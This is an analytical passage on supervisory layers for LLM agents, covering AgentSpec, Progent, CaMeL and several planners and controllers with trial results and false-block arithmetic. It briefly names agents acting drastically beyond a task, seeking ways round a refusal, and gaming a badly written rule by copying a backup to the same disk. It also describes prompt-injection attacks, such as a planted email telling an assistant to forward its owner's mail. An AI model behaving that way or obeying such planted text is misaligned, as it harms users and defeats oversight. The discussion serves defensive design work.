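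CATALINA, an agent design from 2025, has an actual controller. Cossentino, Averna and colleagues describe it in *The Agent Working Cycle in CATALINA* and based it on theories of executive control and consciousness other than Baddeley's. The agent consists of more than 13,000 lines of hand-written Java, uses no language model, and drives a simulated car between cities. Separate modules inhibit distractions, switch between goals, make plans and carry them out.

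The module that filters information uses a score between 0 and 1 for the importance of each goal and each observation. When the agent is pursuing a goal with importance s, it ignores any observation that scores below this threshold:

threshold = s + (1 − s)/2

For example, if cleaning up the storage had an importance of 0.6, the threshold would be 0.8, and a lawyer's email with a score of 0.5 would never reach the part of the agent that plans. This error would be similar to a false block, but harder to notice than a blocked action because nothing visible would happen. Cossentino and colleagues currently set the scores by hand, and an observation gets the same score whatever the agent is doing. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Whoever sets the scores also has to anticipate what will matter, just as the author of a gate's rules does.

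CATALINA also replans, which a gate doesn't do. Before each action, it checks whether the action's conditions hold. If they don't, it treats the previous action as having failed, doesn't carry out the next one, and makes a new plan from its current situation. Before choosing between routes, it also discards any that would break a pollution limit, so it never has to recover from choosing one of those.

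### What to send back with a refusal

A language-model agent also has to make a new plan when a gate blocks a deletion it attempted, and how well it can do so depends partly on what the gate sends back.

| The gate's reply | What the agent can infer | A likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Error" | Something went wrong | Try again, or try another tool |
| "Refused by policy" | A rule forbids the deletion | Skip the folder, or look for a way round the rule |
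| "Not deleted. No second verified copy found." | The folder still exists, and it may be the only copy | Leave the folder alone, or ask for a copy |
| The same, plus "This applies to every tool. You may move the folder to cheaper storage, or ask IT." | Which options remain | Propose moving the folder |

The first reply is the most dangerous because the agent could mistake a deliberate refusal for a technical fault. The agent at PocketOS tried something far more drastic than its task required when it met an obstacle, although no gate had refused anything in that case.

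The reply should also make clear that nothing has changed. Otherwise the agent might count the folder's space as freed and report that it had finished. If a call has several parts and the gate blocks only one, the agent needs to know which parts ran.

Even after a complete reply, the agent must still choose the next step. Suppose the company wants to cut its storage bill by £400 a month and the agent has already saved £150. Deleting the backup folder, which costs £300 a month, would have met the target. Moving it to slower storage at £60 a month would save £240, for a total of £390. The agent could then look for another £10 or report the shortfall. To find this option, the agent must keep track of the goal, which is a smaller bill rather than fewer folders, and have the price of the slower storage, but a gate can protect the backup without either fact.

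Telling the agent exactly how to satisfy the rule is risky. If the reply includes only the requirement for a second copy, the agent might copy the folder onto the same disk and then delete the original, which would pass a badly written rule and save no money. If the reply also includes the purpose, such as "the data must survive the failure of one disk", the agent is more likely to choose something useful. The rule should still require a separate disk, because the agent may ignore the purpose.

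A detailed reply could also help an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent's context, by revealing which conditions would allow a deletion. Or it might disclose confidential information, such as an unannounced lawsuit. In those cases, the gate could send the agent a short refusal with the name of a person to ask, and send that person the full reason. The agent would have less information to plan with, so more of these tasks would have to wait for a person to respond.

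The refusal then has to stay effective for the rest of the task. If the agent's notes contain "large, old, delete" from the morning and the gate's reply from the afternoon, the model may later use the morning's note, much as Wang and Sun's models gave outdated words. It would be safer for a program to replace the old entry with "only copy, keep" than to add another line and instruct the model to ignore the first. If the agent still tries to delete the folder, the gate will refuse again and the backup will survive. But the agent could keep trying indefinitely, so the system should pass the task to a person after two or three identical refusals.

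### Functions that need another component

An agent that loses track of which records are current needs a context manager, software that controls what the language model reads. The context manager can follow fixed rules when each new record replaces an old one, but messages like the lawyer's email require judgement. An agent that forgets its goals needs a lasting store for them and something that makes it update the store. Neither component needs to be able to block an action.

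A planner should divide work between jobs, switch between them and choose what to do after a refusal. The planner could be the agent's own language model, a hand-written program like CATALINA, or a set of modules that includes a monitor. It needs access to the goal, the current state of the work and the remaining options.

The evidence on language models therefore supports a version of premise 4, but not one that justifies adding a gate. It suggests that some agents have had trouble keeping information current and holding on to hidden plans, and a gate improves neither ability. A gate can limit the damage, however. If the agent relies on an outdated record and tries to delete the only backup, a gate with its own accurate record will stop it. If the same mistake leads the agent to keep a huge folder of useless files, the agent never proposes a deletion for the gate to check, and the company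 keeps paying for the space.

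## What trials of supervisory layers on AI agents show

Premise 5 of the analogy argument is that a fixed software component could do the central executive's job. Researchers can test this by running an agent with and without a supervisory layer and measuring how many harmful actions the layer stops, how many useful tasks it keeps the agent from completing, and how much time it adds.

Supervisory layers differ in what decides whether an action goes ahead. Some are fixed gates, some are learned guards, and some are mixed, with a model writing rules or plans that code enforces, as in *Sapien*. Only fixed layers test premise 5 directly, but several of the best-known trials used learned or mixed ones.

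### A planner with a monitor

In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built a planner from six modules, each a separately prompted copy of the language model GPT-4. They compare the modules to parts of the brain. The "monitor" corresponds to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts, and the "orchestrator" to the front of the prefrontal cortex. The version in *Nature Communications* is titled *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

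The planner works like this:

1. A "task decomposer" sets a subgoal.
2. An "actor" proposes two possible moves.
3. The monitor checks each move against the rules of the task. If a move breaks one, the monitor explains why and the actor tries again.
4. A "predictor" works out where the permitted moves would lead, and an "evaluator" estimates how far each result is from the goal.
5. The orchestrator decides whether the planner has reached the subgoal, and therefore when to move on or stop.

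The orchestrator has the grander name, but the monitor is the part that resembles a gate.

Mondal and colleagues tested the planner on several tasks, including a text version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves numbers between three lists. Only the last number in a list can move, and it can only join a list in which every number is smaller. The researchers then removed modules one at a time:

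| Version | Problems solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, with two worked examples | 46% | 12% |
| Full planner | 74% | 0% |
| Planner without the task decomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Planner without looking ahead | 32% | 0% |
| Planner without the monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the monitor hurt performance the most. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this effect, because a plan with any invalid move counted as a failure, even if it reached the goal.

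The monitor was also a learned model, GPT-4, which read the two rules and reasoned about each move. A few lines of ordinary code could have applied the same rules exactly, but Mondal and colleagues did not try that. If ten rounds produced no approved move, the planner used the actor's latest proposal anyway, so a layer built this way would not protect a backup for long.

In one run, the planner failed on six of 24 problems even though the monitor made no mistakes in blocking moves. In all six cases, the actor and evaluator chose legal moves that made no progress, and in five the planner got stuck in a loop.

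The planner was also slow. It made about 43 language model calls per problem, which might be acceptable for one important decision but not for every file in a company's storage.

### Rules that the agent applies to itself

*Think Before You Act* also starts from how the brain works, but it has the agent check its own actions. Before each important action, software copies the relevant rules into the agent's instructions. The language model then reasons about whether the action complies and chooses to proceed, change the action or refer it to a person. People write the rules, but the model applies them, so the check is learned rather than fixed.

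The trial used agents that manage a supermarket's supply chain. It covered four situations, with ten differently worded runs of each:

| Situation | Right response | Correct runs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
| Placing a $45,000 order | Ask a person | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contacting an unverified supplier | Use a verified one | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
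| Replacing a supplier during a disruption | Ask a person | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

The mistake with the $45,000 order is hard to excuse, even with a success rate of 95%. Any order above $10,000 needed a person's approval, and code that compares two numbers would have been right all ten times. *Think Before You Act* attributes both errors to ambiguous wording in the requests and recommends adding a deterministic layer where an application can't tolerate such errors.

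The supplier case shows more of what a model can add. A fixed rule could have refused anyone not on the register of verified suppliers, but the agent also found a suitable replacement.

*Think Before You Act* concludes that rules inside an agent's reasoning produce more consistent and robust behaviour than external enforcement. The trial can't support this conclusion because it had no external gate for comparison. It also provides little evidence about false blocks. Only the sales lookup tested whether the agent would allow an acceptable action, and ten correct runs out of ten are statistically compatible with a false-block rate as high as 26%.

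In *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents*, Kim (2025) moved control outside the language model. The model proposes a step and cites stored evidence for it. A separate controller then checks the step's preconditions, refuses repeated calls and determines when the task is finished. Kim describes these checks as rule-like, so the controller is mostly fixed. The paper cites Baddeley on the limits of working memory, not on the central executive, and Kim does not present the system as a model of human cognition.

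The tasks were to choose a travel destination by temperature, send an email only if the recipient was in the contacts, and generate an image only if a condition was met. Kim's system succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% to 76.8% for four agents that used the same language model but kept everything in one prompt. Kim's system made about half as many redundant calls as those agents and took about as long.

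On the travel task alone, success was 78.6% without the controller and 80.1% without the separate memory. The 86.3% is an average over three tasks, so it isn't a precise baseline for either figure. When Kim removed the controller, the agent again took some premature actions, a kind of error that a gate should prevent. These were mistakes in following instructions, and nobody was trying to make the agent do harm.

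### Rules that people write by hand

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides the most direct test of premise 5. It presents a small language for writing rules, which software checks while an agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or ask the language model to think again. Asking the model to think again relies on its learned judgement, but the other responses can be entirely fixed.

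One trial tested an agent that controls a robotic arm by giving it dangerous instructions, such as to pour water onto a laptop. The rule for pouring lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the agent from pouring onto anything else. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, compared with none when the rules were in place.

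The agent also completed fewer safe tasks, 54.26% instead of 58.62%, so it lost about one in 13 of those it would otherwise have finished. Checking a rule's conditions took about a millisecond, while the agent typically ran for almost ten seconds.

This is strong evidence for the narrow version of premise 5, in which the forbidden actions are named in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the hazards. They developed the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest, so the test cases were new examples of known types of danger. Many hazards were alike, and the pouring rule alone prevented 96 of them. The trial did not test whether fixed rules can detect a danger that nobody anticipated.

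A second trial gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent refused some. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In 58 of the remaining 89 cases, the agent had written code without the requested fault, so the rules had nothing to flag. Most of the other 31 involved "side channel" vulnerabilities, for which the rule flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

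The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them (17%) run because they could do no harm. All 58 came from four categories in which every flagged program was harmless. Dropping the rules for those categories would therefore have removed all the false flags without releasing any program that the researchers judged harmful. Fixed rules have a practical advantage here, because their mistakes tend to cluster where a person can find them.

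The trial is less informative about the storage agent. In one category, deleting sensitive files, the agent refused all 30 requests by itself, so the rule had nothing to check.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. These caught 87% of the risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. One of the generated rules banned pouring, so the agent could not water a plant. Another made a car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Code enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones, so fixed enforcement doesn't make up for poor judgement in writing them. But o1 is now an old model, and a current one might write better rules.

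### Instructions hidden in the data

Other layers address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails an AI assistant and tells it to forward all its owner's emails. The assistant has to read emails to do its job, and may mistake this one for a request from its owner.

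Many researchers test defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with attacks hidden in the information that tools return. They count how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit which tools an agent can use, and with what details, during a particular task. Suppose the storage agent's job is to sort a folder of photographs. The process would run roughly as follows:

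1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows the agent to list and move the photographs. Everything else is forbidden.
2. Code checks each tool call against the policy and blocks any call that the policy does not allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose changes to the policy.
4. A program compares the old policy with the new one. If the new one only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. If it adds any, someone has to approve it.

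If a text file among the photographs contains a hidden instruction to email the customer records to a stranger, the language model might propose permission to send email. The comparison in the last step would flag this as an expansion of permissions, and a careful user would refuse it.

Progent is a mixed system because a model writes the policy and code enforces it. Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another set of tests from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these trials, the software automatically approved every expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded.

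Only 6% of the policy changes needed approval, so the reviewer's job was manageable. Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would reject a malicious address on sight, but the storage company's reviewer might not recognise one.

A layer like Progent prevents far fewer attacks when the agent's model already resists most of them. With GPT-4o, Progent prevented about 39 successful attacks per 100 attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent cut this to 0.5%. The relative improvement was similar for both models.

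Shi and colleagues also attacked the language model that updates the policy, using hidden text meant to make it add permissions. This raised the attack success rate only slightly, even though the software approved every change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on someone having written a correct and complete policy, and because it checks only tool calls. If a hidden instruction makes the agent tell the user something false, no tool call occurs, so Progent can't block it.

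A more thorough approach keeps hidden instructions away from the part of the agent that plans. In CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, one language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another extracts facts from emails, files and web pages but cannot call tools. Code runs the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. A hostile email could still supply a false fact, such as a wrong address, but it could not add a step to the plan.

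Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) illustrates the data rules with a calendar invitation. If an attacker substitutes their own email address for a participant's, the code blocks the invitation because the event details were not shared with that address. The agent can still send other invitations, so this is more precise than banning the calendar tool.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report that an agent protected by CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84%. The protected agent therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks. Aktagon reports 300 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro without CaMeL and none with it.

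CaMeL is also mixed, since a model writes the plan. It requires engineers to rebuild the agent, whereas they can put AgentSpec or Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) addresses a further problem in systems with several agents. An instruction hidden in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another agent, so a defence has to track the data between agents too.

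### Fixed checks against learned detectors

Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare Progent with three learned guards, which are models trained to detect hidden instructions in the text that tools return. All three guards missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. The researchers think the guards had learned to recognise attacks like those in their training data and could not generalise to AgentDojo's.

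Some of the cost appears in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed while under attack:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Learned detector | 32% |
| Marking off tool results as data | 66% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 70% |

The detector roughly halved the number of completed tasks, but not all of the lost tasks were false blocks. AgentDojo's standard detector aborts the whole task when it finds a hidden instruction, so the user's task fails even when the detector is right. Progent refuses a single call and lets the agent carry on. A designer could choose either response for a fixed gate or a learned guard.

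In some AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it is supposed to pay. No defence could complete those tasks, so the benchmark's scores understate how useful a defended agent would be.

The comparison with Progent does not show that fixed rules beat learned judgement. Progent checks the agent's actions, while the detectors check the text coming in. Progent can therefore block a call that falls outside its policy without determining whether the text that led to it was an attack, which a detector has to do. Progent's rules also depend on a learned model, because GPT-4o writes its policies. GPT-4o is more capable than the detectors and far larger, as one of them has only 86 million parameters.

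A supervisory layer seems to work better when a model decides what a task requires before the agent has read anything hostile than when a model checks everything the agent reads for hostility.

### Ten bad actions in ten thousand

Test results can make a supervisory layer look more accurate than it would be in daily use, because tests contain so many bad actions.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are inappropriate, and a supervisory layer catches 90% of the inappropriate actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The layer will block 9 inappropriate actions and about 100 of the 9,990 appropriate ones, so only about 8% of its blocks will be correct.

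The general formula for the share of blocks that are correct is:

share correct = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

- c is the share of bad actions that the layer catches, here 0.9.
- b is the base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, here 0.001.
- f is the false-block rate, here 0.01.

Catching the last bad action would barely change the result, since 10 correct blocks out of 110 is still only 9%. Reducing false blocks helps far more:

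| False-block rate | Good actions blocked | Bad actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

If a person spends three minutes reviewing each block, 109 reviews take about five and a half hours, and the reviewer sees about 11 good actions for every bad one. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right 92% of the time but would release all nine bad actions, so the layer would only have caused a delay.

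Most reviewers would do better than that, but they learn that most blocked actions are harmless and may get into the habit of approving them. If that habit leads them to release three of the nine bad actions the layer blocked, the company stops six out of ten, even though the layer still catches 90% in every test.

False blocks also add up over a task. If each task takes 20 actions and false blocks occur at random, a rate of 1% per action will interrupt about 18% of tasks. That helps explain why the general rules tested by Kekatos and colleagues flagged so many harmless runs.

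A layer can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. A hundred unnecessary reviews might cost the company a few hundred pounds, and losing the customer records would cost far more. But the layer only helps if reviewers stay attentive, and the simplest way to help them is to have the layer check fewer actions. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 actions are deletions and all 10 bad actions are among them. A layer with the same error rates that checks only deletions would block 9 bad actions and about 5 good ones. Nearly two-thirds of its blocks would be correct, so reviewers would have good reason to read each one.

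This favours narrow rules about serious, irreversible actions. It applies equally to a learned guard, which could also check only deletions.

The same arithmetic applies to the trials. In the AgentSpec coding trial, 83% of the flags were correct, but every request was meant to be risky. If half of the 10,000 actions in the example had been bad, the layer with the 1% false-block rate would have been right in 99% of its blocks. That accuracy would not carry over to an agent that sorts folders, because few of its actions would be bad.

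### What the comparisons isolate

A supervisory layer might help because it is separate from the agent, because its rules are fixed, or because it resembles the brain. None of these trials changed one of these features while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show which one explains any benefit.

| Trial | Type of check | What the comparison changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mondal and colleagues' planner, with and without its monitor | Learned | Whether anything checked the moves |
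| Kim's system, with and without its controller | Mostly fixed | Checks on actions, repeated calls and stopping, all together |
| *Think Before You Act* | Learned | Nothing except the time added |
| AgentSpec, with and without rules | Fixed | Whether anything enforced the rules |
| Progent against learned detectors | Mixed against learned | What the layer reads, the model behind it and what happens after an alarm |
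| CaMeL against an undefended agent | Mixed | Most of the agent's design |

Mondal and colleagues come closest to testing whether the monitor needs to be separate from the agent. They gave GPT-4 worked examples that explained each move, so that it could reason about the rules while planning. It still made invalid moves 22% of the time, whereas the full planner, which included a separate monitor, made none. Removing other modules from the planner did not bring the invalid moves back, so the monitor was what prevented them. But the monitor made additional calls to GPT-4 for every move, and the agent might have done as well if it had stopped after each move and checked it in the same conversation.

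The paper also cites earlier evidence that language models often propose impossible routes that they can correctly identify as impossible when asked separately. This is a good reason to check routes with a separate question, but not to use a separate system, since the same model can do both tasks.

None of these trials compares code with a language model applying the same fixed rules to the same facts. AgentSpec's trials with o1 varied who wrote the rules, but code applied them in both cases. The $45,000 order suggests that code would do better where a rule only compares numbers.

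The idea that resembling the brain makes a supervisory layer more effective has the least support. AgentSpec, Progent and CaMeL stopped most or all of the harmful actions in their tests, and their designs are not based on Baddeley's model. The planner's monitor would have checked the same moves even if its designers had never mentioned the anterior cingulate cortex. A real test of the idea would compare the gate with a design that follows Norman and Shallice more closely, such as one that makes the agent more likely to ask first while it is still choosing what to do.

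A better trial could test one set of rules on the storage agent in three versions. In the first, the agent's instructions would contain the rules. In the second, a separate copy of the same model would apply them, and in the third, code would. All three versions would have the same records of copies and approvals and would send back the same refusals.

To distinguish reliably between a layer that catches 90% of bad actions and one that catches 95%, such a trial would need about 430 bad actions for each version. At the rate of 10 in 10,000, the agent would have to take 430,000 actions to produce that many. Researchers therefore have to plant the bad actions and run a second trial on ordinary work to count the false blocks.
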